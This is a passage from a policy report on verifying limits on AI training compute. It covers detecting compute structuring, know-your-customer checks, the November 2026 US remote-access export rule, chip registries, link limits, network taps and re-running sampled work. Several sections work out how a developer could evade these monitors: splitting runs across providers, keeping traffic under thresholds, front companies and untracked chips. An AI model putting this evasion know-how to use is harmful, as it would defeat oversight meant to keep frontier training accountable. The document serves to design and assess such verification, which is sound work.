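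Ansari also expects the boundary to become less useful as models gain more of their ability from extra computation during use, because a limit on training alone will cover a shrinking share of what makes a system capable. Ansari finds no comprehensive framework for governing that computation.

### Compute structuring and how to detect it

Compute structuring, like the splitting of bank deposits it is named after, keeps each part of a job below a reporting limit. It can also mean altering a job so that it looks like another type of work. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, describe three forms:

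- **In sequence:** the developer cuts a run into stages under different accounts or providers, and each stage continues from the weights that the last one produced.
- **In parallel:** several accounts each train a replica of the same model and exchange updates.
- **Masked:** the developer makes training look like some other kind of work.

They propose two algorithms to detect all three. One labels each job separately, and the other adds up the jobs of a single customer. The labelling works as follows:

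1. The provider identifies the customer and asks what the job is for. If the customer declares it as training, the provider labels it "training".
2. Otherwise, the provider works out the job's total theoretical operations, its operations per second and the bandwidth of the links between its servers.
3. If all three figures reach their thresholds, the label is "training". If only one or two do, it is "potentially training", and if none does, it is "non-training".

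Seferis and Fist set the thresholds low because they consider an unnecessary inspection less harmful than a missed run. For a legal limit of 10^26 FLOP, they suggest labelling jobs from 10^24 FLOP upwards, so that the pieces of a divided run also attract attention. They would set the speed threshold so low that anyone staying below it would need three to four years to train a frontier model, and they would match the bandwidth threshold to the fast links between current AI chips.

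The pooling algorithm starts with one customer and that customer's list of jobs:

1. The provider picks out the jobs that could be training.
2. For every period covered by the list, it adds up the computation of jobs that follow one another.
3. It does the same for jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data.
4. It then adds up combinations of both kinds.
5. If any total reaches the legal limit, or any combined speed reaches the speed threshold, the customer is due for inspection.

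In the ten-way split described earlier, each site's rental would exceed the speed threshold by itself. The threshold is the speed needed to reach 10^26 FLOP in three years, about 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second, or 2,600 H100s at 40% utilisation. Each site would need about 4,500 H100s. The provider would need to add rentals together only if the run were split across about twenty sites or more.

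This would require a large number of inspections. The world's AI chips at the end of 2025 were enough for about 7,700 rentals of 2,600 H100s each, and the great majority of large customers break no rules. Seferis and Fist think the burden is tolerable because only a few companies can pay for frontier training. But many more can pay for a tenth or a twentieth of it.

A lower legal limit would make the provider's task much harder. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP and the provider lowered the thresholds in proportion, it would have to identify jobs of 10^22 FLOP or more, an amount three H100s can perform in 100 days. The speed threshold would fall to 26 H100s, which fit in four standard servers. The algorithms would then flag so many ordinary businesses and universities that they would hardly narrow the search.

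### Whether the assumptions hold

It is plausible that fewer than ten providers could host a complete frontier run, but not that so few could host one part of a divided run. The companies outside the five largest owners held about 29% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or nearly 6 million H100-equivalents. Not all of that is for rent, but 4,500 H100s is a small fraction of it. Heim and colleagues argue that dividing a run to stay under the threshold would take more than ten providers, because each new generation of models needs about ten times as much computation as the last. That holds for a run ten times above the threshold, but a run only slightly above it needs just two providers.

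Seferis and Fist say that the exact number of providers does not matter. However, it affects the politics more than the calculations, because each additional provider is another company, perhaps in another country, that has to take part.

A provider can fairly easily detect a run divided among several of its own data centers, because it already holds all the records. When a run is divided among providers, the pooling algorithm works only if they report large jobs to each other or to a central body. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that such reporting is only partly in place, and see the main difficulty as political. Competitors do not like to reveal their customers, and exchanging this information may break antitrust law.

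Cryptography could ease these concerns. Heim and Egan propose *private set intersection*, which lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. A provider would learn only that a customer close to the threshold was also renting a lot elsewhere. But the totals would omit anything customers rent from providers outside the scheme. Kryś and colleagues judged in 2025 that work on customer checks and monitoring was progressing too slowly to deal with the risk.

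**A known customer.** The pooling algorithm starts with a customer's identity. If two companies rent chips for the same run and no provider connects them, the algorithm never adds their jobs together, whatever the thresholds. Heim and colleagues warn that customers can falsify much of the information providers normally collect, so pooling depends on how well the provider establishes who is behind an account.

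In principle, providers could search for traffic between jobs under different names and treat those jobs as one. They would then have to compare all suspicious jobs with each other instead of looking at one customer at a time. Searching for direct links would not be enough, because in Decoupled DiLoCo the sites communicate only through a central program. A monitor would have to notice that several jobs were contacting the same outside address.

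Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants to finish a training run within about 18 months. They count detection as successful if it forces the run to take three years or longer, because competitors will have moved ahead by then. Competitive pressure would be weaker under an agreement, and a government might well accept a run of four or five years.

The test for total computation does not depend on speed, so it should eventually catch a slow run too. But as written, the algorithm counts only jobs that are running or booked, so a stage that ended last year would no longer count. Providers could fix this at little cost by keeping billing records for as long as an agreement lasts.

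To mask a training run, a customer can add useless calculations or traffic, but cannot remove the computation that training needs. Seferis and Fist conclude that a run that exceeds the thresholds will still exceed them however it is disguised. This is convincing as long as the provider uses billing records, because the customer has to rent the chips either way.

A provider cannot reliably estimate computation from electricity use alone, because the energy a chip uses per operation depends on the number format, the data and other choices the customer controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured this effect on Nvidia A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). In the worst case, a power record could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity in the declared format. Strict additional checks, including rerunning the declared work, reduced the figure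 to 5.9%.

The argument about masking shows only that a disguise cannot hide the size of a job, and a large job is legal if it is inference. The labelling algorithm filters for size, so once the provider has flagged a customer, an inspection still has to establish what the chips were doing. The disguises that mislead classifiers matter again at that stage.

### How little data the sites need to exchange

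Parallel structuring leaves a trace because replicas have to exchange updates over the network. Seferis and Fist knew of experiments that reduced this traffic about 500-fold, but only for models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on four servers. They doubted that the method would scale and argued that even a thousandfold reduction would leave plenty of traffic to detect.

Later runs have weakened the first of these points. Covenant-72B had more than 70 times as many parameters as the largest model they considered. They also noted that the experiments were three orders of magnitude below the state of the art. That gap has not closed, but it matters little to a monitor enforcing a fixed limit.

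Covenant-72B also shows how low the threshold for data exchange would have to be. Seferis and Fist would set it by multiplying the size of a frontier model by its expected number of updates, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude to be safe. For a model with 100 billion parameters and an update every five seconds, ordinary training would exchange about 350 petabytes in 100 days. Lowering that a thousandfold gives a threshold of 350 terabytes. Streaming DiLoCo, which sends about 400 times less data than ordinary training, would still exceed it.

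A traffic threshold set to catch ordinary training would miss a site in the Covenant run. The site's upload speed limited it to about 1 gigabyte per exchange, and it made one exchange roughly every 21 minutes. At that rate it would send less than 7 terabytes in 100 days, an average of about 6.5 megabits per second. To catch it, the threshold would have to be some 50,000 times lower than the traffic of ordinary training. A site with thousands of chips would finish its steps sooner and might exchange updates more often, so its average traffic could be considerably higher.

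Seferis and Fist reply that a provider could look for signs other than volume. A conventional training job has little reason to exchange data with outside machines, so a provider could treat any job that looks like training and does so as suspicious. A training run split across sites would also exchange data at regular intervals. However, lawful developers back up their work, and one backup of a 72-billion-parameter model with its optimiser state is nearly 900 gigabytes. Eight such backups sent to storage elsewhere would contain more data than the Covenant site sent in 100 days. Kryś and colleagues think that an operator could probably disguise the timing as well.

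Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the algorithms fail completely if the parts of a run can train with almost no exchange of data. Their example is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts, called experts, to process each token. Researchers have trained such experts separately and then joined them with a short period of further training, though only at a small scale. Each expert's training would look like an independent job, because no traffic would connect it to the others until the end. Seferis and Fist expect that monitors might then need proof from the hardware of what each job computed.

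## Know-your-customer checks as evidence of compliance

Adding up a customer's jobs, as Seferis and Fist propose, works only if the provider knows who the customer is. In know-your-customer (KYC) checks, the provider verifies the identity of its customers and of whoever owns or controls them, usually before it opens a large account. The United States has begun adding such checks to its export rules for AI chips, and since November 2026 it has expected data centers abroad to know which companies are behind their customers.

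### What the checks establish

A thorough check covers a customer's identity, ownership and location. For a company, identity means a registered legal name, supported by documents from a company register. Ownership takes longer to establish because the company may belong to a second company, which may belong to a third, and the provider has to follow the chain to the top. Location means where the customer and its parent company have their headquarters, and sometimes where its staff log in from. The check depends on documents that other people issue, and some countries do not publish who owns a company.

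The checks do not show what a customer does with the chips. A provider can ask, which is the first step in Seferis and Fist's labelling method, but the answer is only the customer's own statement. The checks also do not show whether customers are working together. If ten companies with different owners each rent a tenth of the chips for the 10^26 FLOP example, each from a different provider, every provider can complete an honest, accurate check, and its records will not include the other nine companies.

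Know-your-customer checks suit export controls better than a cap on training runs. An export control depends on who the customer is, so a verified name and owner can settle whether a rental is allowed. A cap applies to everyone, so a company can pass every check and still break it. Under a cap, verified names mainly help providers add up each customer's rentals and help inspectors know whom to visit.

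### A method taken from banking

Banks in most countries must verify who opens an account, find out who owns their corporate clients, watch for unusual payments and report suspicious ones to the authorities. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require something similar of companies that rent out AI computing power.

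One of their arguments was that export controls had a gap, since they restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies but not the rental of the same chips abroad. They also argued that controls on rental can be more precise, because a provider can limit how much a customer rents and cut off access at any time, whereas a government can do little about a chip after it has allowed the sale. The records would also give governments some warning of unusually large AI projects.

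The scheme would cover only customers above a threshold of computing power, which the government would adjust as technology changed. Providers would keep records on these customers and report high-risk ones. Egan and Heim also thought that the government would need more technical staff to run the scheme, and that other countries would have to adopt similar rules for it to keep working.

The banking rules have a discouraging record. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze less than 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. Cloud providers should have an easier task with very large runs, because few customers rent $140 million worth of chips in 100 days. But a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost only about $1.4 million at the same price, an ordinary bill for many companies.

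Banks also have an advantage over cloud providers, because the sender and recipient of a payment normally each have a bank that has checked their identity. A cloud customer can copy the weights from a training run elsewhere without any second institution recording who received them.

The US Commerce Department took up part of the idea in January 2024, when it proposed a rule for American cloud providers and the foreign resellers of their services. The rule would have required them to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, verify their identity and find out who really owned them. It would also have required them to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The identification requirement came from an order President Trump signed in January 2021, and the reporting requirement came from the 2023 executive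 order that Trump later revoked. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the rule, and the Trump administration appears not to have revived it.

Customer checks returned in January 2026 as a condition for selling chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which administers export controls within the US Commerce Department, had previously presumed that it would refuse such sales, but it now reviews applications case by case for chips below certain limits on speed and memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200. One condition is that the buyer carry out "rigorous" KYC checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. The US government relies on companies in China and Macau to check their own customers, and its main way to enforce this is probably to refuse further shipments.

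### How the November 2026 rule works

American export law had long treated renting a chip differently from shipping one. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that its regulations did not cover computing power supplied over a network, and confirmed this in 2014. A company that needed a licence to import a chip could therefore use the same chip remotely in another country without a licence.

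The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows this exception. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so the public can still comment on it while it is in force. According to the press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

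The rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if the supplier has "knowledge" that they will go to a data center that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies from Macau or from countries under US arms embargoes, including China. It does not ban rental. The threshold for a significant amount is 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of chip speed. The Bureau decides each application case by case.

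US export regulations define "knowledge" broadly. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it if a company consciously disregards the facts or deliberately avoids learning them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the supplier's knowledge at the time of the transaction is what counts. A supplier that investigates properly but is still deceived by a customer may have had no "knowledge", so the absence of a violation by the supplier does not prove that the customer was honest.

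A company falls under the rule if it or its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its ownership chain, has its headquarters in a listed country. A Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai group therefore counts as Chinese. Data centers and chip exporters must also look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. The provider's file should therefore record a Chinese investor's minority stake in a Malaysian firm, even if the stake alone would probably not trigger the licence requirement.

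A data center may start serving Chinese companies a year after it buys its chips. If this takes it above the threshold, the owner or operator then needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original sale. A provider therefore has to keep checking its customers for as long as it operates the chips. The rule also covers chips built into foreign-made servers.

Data centers that already exceeded the threshold before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those without one may "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a provider that replaces its chips every few years, but it would matter less to one that had all the chips it needed.

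**Recommender systems.** The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users, because the Bureau says they do not pose the same threat to national security. This exemption depends on the purpose of a job, while the rest of the rule depends on the customer's identity. Companies train recommender systems on the same chips as language models, so even if a classifier correctly detected training, a provider could not tell from that whether the exemption applied.

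A second part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly reports. These reports could also help a monitor, because they show where large shipments have gone.

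The restrictions on remote access apply to data centers abroad. They appear not to cover those in the United States, whose operators the 2024 proposal would have covered.

### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 990 × 16 = 15,840. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but each has half as many bits, so the TPP stays the same. The threshold in H100s is therefore:

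12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 760 chips

With power for cooling and other equipment, these would draw about 1 megawatt. At 40% utilisation, each performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they could perform:

760 × 4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP

This is more than twice the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty and about a quarter of the EU's threshold. About 340 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would also reach the threshold, if eight of them equal 18 H100s.

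The threshold limits how fast a customer can compute, but not the total over time. The table shows what a customer could do with slightly fewer chips than the threshold. Its last two columns use Epoch AI's rule of thumb to account for the efficiency lost by dividing a run.

| Size of run | Time needed at one site just below the threshold | Sites needed to finish in 100 days, each below the threshold | H100s at all sites together |
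|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 38 days | 1 | 290 |
| 10^25 FLOP | About 13 months | 6 | 4,100 |
| 10^26 FLOP | Over 10 years | 93 | 70,000 |

The rule is an obstacle to a run of 10^26 FLOP but not to one of 10^24 FLOP. For the larger run, a company would need 93 sites (a rough extrapolation) to stay below the threshold at each one, and its rental bill would rise from about $140 million to $340 million.

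The threshold's effect also depends on whose chips count towards the total. The Bureau's explanation refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes access for "companies". If the threshold applied to each customer separately, a site could rent 750 H100s to each of any number of Chinese companies without a licence, but if it applied to all of them together, the second such customer would take the site over the limit. The word "aggregate" fits the stricter reading, although it may refer only to adding up the speeds of individual chips.

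### Linked sites and unrelated providers

A company could easily avoid a per-building threshold by renting in several buildings, so the rule also covers the total computing power that a customer can use across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities whose networks allow them to share resources, balance workloads and copy data so that they act as one. A digital connection is enough, so the sites can be far apart.

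This should catch a provider that sells several sites as a single cloud. Suppose it has data centers in three countries and gives one Chinese company access to 400 H100s in each. No site reaches the threshold alone, but together they provide 1,200 chips, well above it. The clause would probably also cover an arrangement like Google DeepMind's training run across four US regions, if a foreign provider offered it to a Chinese customer.

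The definition is much less likely to cover unrelated providers. Low-communication training copies data between sites, but the customer's own software sends it over the ordinary internet. The two companies' data centers do not share resources or balance workloads between them. Even if the Bureau read the definition more broadly, each supplier would still have to know about the arrangement. A provider that sees one customer with 700 H100s and some traffic to an outside address has little reason to suspect that a competitor is renting out another 700.

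The clause may also lead providers to separate their sites, possibly for sound legal reasons. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several data centers to consider whether to run computing for customers from listed countries separately. Separation would stop a conventional training run from spreading over the whole network, but would do little against a training method that needs only ordinary internet links.

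An agreement on training limits would need a definition of a cluster that covers separate sites working on the same job, like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Know-your-customer files could help monitors apply that definition if a central body can compare the files and notice when several accounts share a parent company, director or source of payment.

### Overseas rentals before and after the rule

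Chinese companies have made extensive use of foreign data centers. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, was to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a data center in Jakarta. By the conversion used above, that is around 5,200 H100-equivalents, nearly seven times the new threshold. The rules at the time allowed the arrangement, so it did not depend on hiding the customer. Cases like this show the scale of the demand, but they are weak evidence of how well KYC checks would work against a customer using a false identity.

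According to Stan, US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, of passing Nvidia chips on. These allegations of possible concealment remain unproven. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) relays reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and of some chips possibly reaching China. Nvidia said in 2025 that its own inquiry had found no reason to believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

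Whatever the truth about Megaspeed, the dispute shows a limit of customer checks. Nvidia knew who its customer was, but it was disputed who was behind that customer and where the chips ended up. The main public answer came from Nvidia, which had a commercial interest in the result. An independent inspector could have established whether the chips were still in place by physically counting them, but this would not have identified their remote users.

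Nvidia began to limit its customers' Chinese business shortly before the new rule. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reported on 7 November that foreign cloud providers had to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, instead describes a refusal to supply customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. A provider that charges its Chinese customers higher prices could meet the second limit but not the first.

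Nvidia limits the share of a provider's chips that can be rented to Chinese companies, whereas the government's threshold is a fixed amount. A provider with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 to Chinese companies and stay within Nvidia's limit, although this would be more than six times the government's threshold. A small provider that rented 600 of its 1,000 H100s to Chinese companies would break Nvidia's limit but remain below the government's threshold.

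Some sellers of Nvidia chips went further after the rule took effect. According to a CNBC report relayed by Stan and based on two unnamed people, they told neoclouds they would supply no chips if any of the capacity was for Chinese companies. This condition is simpler to apply than either limit because nobody has to measure shares or add up TPP, but it still depends on the neocloud being honest and able to recognise a Chinese company.

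In the week after the rule took effect, owners put thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips up for sale, many of them originally meant for data centers serving Chinese companies. Asian data centers looked for American customers instead, and the price of renting a B300 fell by about 7% in a month. Providers evidently expect the rule to have consequences. But the resales also give monitors more work, because any list of who holds the chips goes out of date when thousands of them are sold.

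### Objections to the rule

Cloud providers' first objection is that they will lose business. One complained in Udinmwen's report that Nvidia's limit "will definitely hurt business", and the government's rule adds to the pressure. China has threatened countermeasures. Morrison Foerster says companies should consider commenting, before the 19 January 2027 deadline, on the threshold and on how the rule adds up linked sites. It also thinks several of the Bureau's statements about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies are contestable.

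The Bureau's press release attributes the writing of the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told Stan that this had never happened with a Bureau rule before. It may also affect enforcement, because the officials who have to interpret terms like "linked data centers" may not be the ones who chose them.

Egan and Heim answered the general complaint about cost by arguing that a threshold spares most customers. Their argument holds for a customer using 760 H100s, which cost about $13 million a year at $2 per chip-hour, so a provider could afford to investigate that customer's ownership. A treaty with a much lower limit would lose this advantage. Three H100s can reach the 10^22 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would require approval, and they cost only about $50,000 a year. Fully investigating every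 such customer would take a noticeable part of the provider's income.

The sellers' reported ban on all Chinese customers is harder to answer. It also excludes small customers and recommender systems, which the government chose not to restrict. If lawful customers cannot rent openly, some will have a reason to hide their identities, and a false name will become weaker evidence of a prohibited training run. Others may move to data centers in China, where foreign monitors see less.

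### When the checked state controls the records

Under an export rule, one state checks other states' companies. The US government does not want to help a Chinese company hide, and a data center in Malaysia could lose its supply of chips if it helps one, so both the provider and the government receiving its reports have some reason to want accurate records.

An agreement to limit training would often lack this protection. Each state would have to convince its rivals that nobody on its territory was exceeding the limit. The KYC records would belong to companies subject to that state's laws, and the customer with the most to hide might be a government agency or a company the government supports. Many states can compel companies to assist their intelligence services in secret. Such a state could order a provider to record a false identity for a customer and forbid its staff to talk about it.

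The state may also control the records that would normally expose a false customer. A provider checks a company's identity against the national register, and the government that runs the register can create a company that looks genuine. Even an honest provider could then complete every check correctly and still have a false name on file.

Know-your-customer checks give no information when an organisation uses its own chips, because there is no customer to check. In that case, a monitor needs records of the organisation's internal projects.

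Customer records are much better evidence when the customer and the provider come from rival states. If a Chinese company rents chips from an American provider, the United States has its own source of information about what the company rents. China has the same advantage when American companies rent from Chinese providers. Export controls reduce this kind of evidence. As Chinese companies lose access to foreign data centers, they are likely to do more of their computing at sites where only Chinese companies keep the records. The November rule may make it harder both for China to train large models and for the United States to verify a later agreement with China.

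### What an outside audit would have to add

An auditor from outside the state would first have to check that the records are complete. The auditor can do this by comparing recorded use with the site's capacity, since each chip can supply only 24 hours of computing a day. A site with 10,000 H100s has 24 million chip-hours available in 100 days. If its invoices and its own declared projects account for 13 million, the provider has to explain the other 11 million. One site in the ten-way split of the 10^26 FLOP example would need about 4,500 H100s for 100 days, or 10.8 million chip-hours, which would just fit within the unexplained 11 million.

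The provider may claim that chips with no billed hours were idle. The auditor could check this against readings from the building's electrical panels, given an independent count of the chips and trustworthy meters. The comparison would expose a customer missing from the records, but the hours would still add up if the provider had billed that customer's usage to a shell company.

The auditor would have to look beyond the provider's files and the state's register to catch an invented customer. The 10.8 million chip-hours would cost about $22 million. A real company that spends this much in 100 days should have staff, a source of money and some product of the work. The auditor could choose which accounts to check, visit the companies and trace the payments back through their banks. A state could still build a convincing front company, but it would have to involve more people and keep more records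 consistent.

The timing of an audit matters more for computing than for some other activities, because a returned chip normally holds no record of who rented it. An auditor who arrives a year later has only the provider's files, which someone may have rewritten. The International Atomic Energy Agency also relies on accounts that states keep of their own nuclear material, but its inspectors can measure the material and check the accounts against it.

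Providers could reduce this problem by sending the auditor a cryptographic hash of their customer records every day. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. It does not reveal the file's contents, but even a small change to the file produces a different code. The auditor could later ask for the records of a particular day and check that they match the hash. This would prevent a provider from rewriting its files undetected after learning of an inspection, but it would not help if the entries were false from the start.

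There are too many large customers for an auditor to investigate them all, but random selection would help, particularly against runs divided among several accounts. If an auditor examines a random share p of all large accounts, the chance of selecting at least one of the n accounts used for a run is about 1 − (1 − p)^n, which rises with n.

| Share of large accounts audited | Chance of selecting a run in one account | Chance of selecting part of a run in ten accounts |
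|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% |
| 25% | 25% | 94% |

Dividing a run makes each part less conspicuous but gives the auditor more chances to select one. The table assumes that every account is in the records and that the provider cannot influence the selection. It gives only the chance of selecting an account; the auditor would still have to recognise one tenth of a training run, which requires evidence about the job itself, such as the chip measurements described earlier.

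The auditor would need access to several providers' records to find the other nine parts. A commercial firm that the provider pays may satisfy a domestic regulator, but a rival state would probably want its own inspectors or an international body to choose the accounts. Providers would worry that these inspectors might pass their customer lists to competitors. Private set intersection, which Heim and Egan suggest for comparisons between providers, could limit what inspectors see until they find a match.

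Some governments will refuse to identify certain customers, because military and intelligence agencies also rent computing power. An agreement could allow this within a fixed quota and count the unexplained chip-hours as if they had all gone into one training run. At 40% utilisation, the 10.8 million chip-hours in the example would count as about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A state could then keep some of its computing secret, but not enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP, provided the quota covered all its data centers together and did not reset every few months.

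## Checks that do not rely on the site or the customer's name

An auditor who works from customer files has to trust what the provider wrote in them. Other proposals examine the chips, the data that pass between them, the results they produce and the people who run them, all of which are harder to fake. Few of these checks exist yet in a form that rival states could rely on.

### Counting and locating the chips

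A chip registry records who holds each AI chip, and owners must report every purchase, transfer and disposal. To check the registry, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors use cameras and hard-to-copy identifiers to follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction.

The samples can be small if the violation is large. Suppose a register lists all 20.2 million of the world's AI chips, and 29,000 are not where their owners say they are. A random sample of about 2,100 chips then has a 95% chance of including a missing one. If the cheat divides the run among ten sites and needs 45,000 chips, a sample of about 1,300 is enough. But if the cheat needs only 290 chips, for a run of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to find and examine about 210,000 to have the same chance.

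Splitting a run into very small pieces makes the missing chips much easier to notice. The table compares a single site with Rahman's cheapest simulated arrangement of sites with at most 16 H100-equivalents each. All the runs last about two years and use 8-bit numbers, and the single site is assumed to reach 40% utilisation.

| Size of run | Chips at one site | Chips at sites of 16 | Number of small sites |
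|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 20 | 32 | 2 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 200 | 540 | 34 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2,000 | 75,000 | 4,706 |

At 10^26 FLOP, cheating takes almost 40 times as many chips as training at a single site. At 10^24 FLOP, it takes only a dozen extra chips, and a register is unlikely to show that so few are missing.

Location checks would make a register harder to falsify. A server at a known place sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. At the speed of signals in optical fibre, a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds must be within 400 km of the server. A cheat can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but cannot make it look closer. The check is precise enough to show that a chip has left the country, though usually not which building it is in. Rahman points out that it would also be a warning if many chips stopped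 replying at once.

Chips already sold are the weak point of these location checks. Rahman reports that current hardware lacks them, and owners can add them only to chips that already have suitable firmware. The gap will last as long as the older chips remain useful. Since one run can mix different kinds of hardware, a cheat could also use registered chips openly and add old, untracked ones. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips are untraceable, more than ten times what even the 75,000-chip run would need.

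A register is much less useful against a cheat who rents chips. Whether the run is in a shared cloud or divided among ten commercial data centers, the chips are in their declared racks and would pass every location check while they trained a prohibited model. The register still gives an auditor a reliable total to compare with the invoices, but the auditor needs other checks to establish what the chips did.

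Meters inside the chips could supply part of that answer. The H100 already counts its operations and data traffic, but Ansari considers these counters weak evidence when the chip's owner is dishonest, because they are debugging tools that firmware can access. One proposed replacement would spread 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with its own usage allowance. The blocks would take up less than 1% of the chip's area, but nobody has built a working prototype.

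### Limiting the links between groups of chips

Another approach is to slow training by restricting communication. In Rahman's simulation, the hardware for a run of 10^25 FLOP at small sites cost $13 million with a connection of 1 gigabit per second at each site. The cost rose to $31 million at 100 megabits per second, $119 million at 30 megabits and $2.8 billion at 10 megabits.

Governments could not realistically limit bandwidth on the public internet. Average American home connections already provide 310 megabits per second for downloads and 57 for uploads, and Rahman concludes that caps low enough to matter would be politically unacceptable. Monitoring the volume of internet traffic would also do little, because each site in the 10^25 FLOP run needs less than 40 megabits per second.

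Limits inside declared data centers are more practical. Under a "fixed set" rule, chips could exchange data at high speed only within a small approved group. DiLoCo works over ordinary connections, so the slower links between groups would need a limit too. Rahman's claim that the rule would block the communication DiLoCo depends on therefore seems too strong.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes that combination. The company would divide a data center into small pods of chips and add equipment that limits each pod's outside traffic to a rate sufficient for inference. It aims to make it uneconomic to train a new model at least ten times the size of today's largest, but does not promise to stop all training.

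The limit would have to be very tight to slow training. One Covenant-72B site had computing power equal to about 18 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips could process at most about 50,000 tokens per second with a model of that size, because inference takes two operations per parameter for each token. Each token takes roughly two bytes to identify, so a site handling only text needs at most about 0.8 megabits per second. The training run's uploads averaged about 6.5 megabits per second. A limit set at what text needs would slow the Covenant method by a factor of about eight, unless its users compressed their updates further. A limit loose enough for images and video might not slow it at all.

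Reinforcement learning is harder to stop this way. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a developer who uses 95% of its computing power, all in monitored data centers, to generate attempts at problems, and secretly calculates the weight updates on the other 5%. The monitored chips do only inference, so a limit designed to allow inference would not stop most of this run. The developer would still have to deliver new weights to the monitored chips regularly, and a tight limit would slow those deliveries.

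Link limits are also poorly suited to a shared cloud, because many customers lawfully train small models. A provider would need to separate its inference halls from its training halls, limit the links in the inference halls, and find some other check for the training halls.

### Recording what enters and leaves

A network recorder, or tap, copies or fingerprints the data on a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recorders on every link between a data center and the outside world. As in the customer-records scheme described earlier, the monitor would receive only hashes, and the operator would have to produce the data behind any hash the monitor asked about.

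This could be a better check on a divided run than a limit on traffic volume. Each site has to send its updates across the boundary, and the recorders would fingerprint them however small they were. An operator who compressed the traffic would still have to plausibly explain any message the monitor selected.

A run that stays inside one data center is harder to detect. The design prevents an operator from taking results out unnoticed, but it does not directly prevent hidden work. A model that its owner trains and uses in the same building might never cross the boundary. The recorders also cannot stop someone from hiding information in ordinary requests to a model, because users can type anything.

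A commercial cloud provider would struggle to explain the traffic because it belongs to thousands of customers, much of it is encrypted, and the provider has promised not to read it. Either each large customer would have to keep its own data and answer the monitor's questions, or the provider would have to place monitored customers behind separate recorders.

Cankaya (2026) estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the equipment at the outer boundary would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data center, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Recording the traffic between machines inside the building would reveal far more, but a recorder could keep only random samples. At 100 gigabytes per second, the traffic at one server would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds. Baker and colleagues add that nobody has yet worked out how to prove from such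 samples that a cluster ran only the program its operator declared.

### Re-running a sample of the work

If an operator says that its chips answered a million requests, a monitor can repeat a few of them and see whether the same answers come out. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, combines this idea with network recorders:

1. Recorders send the monitor hashes of the data that enter and leave the chips, and the operator stores the originals.
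2. The monitor later picks some jobs at random.
3. The operator loads the inputs, outputs, program and weights for those jobs into an isolated computer, which checks them against the hashes.
4. The computer runs each job again and reports whether the results match.

This can catch training because genuine inference divides into small, separate jobs. For example, a model with 100 billion parameters might process a request of 1 million tokens, the length of several books. Anyone who already has the weights and the program needs only about 2 megabytes of input to repeat that job. The calculation takes about 2 × 10^17 operations, plus some more for relating distant parts of the text to each other.

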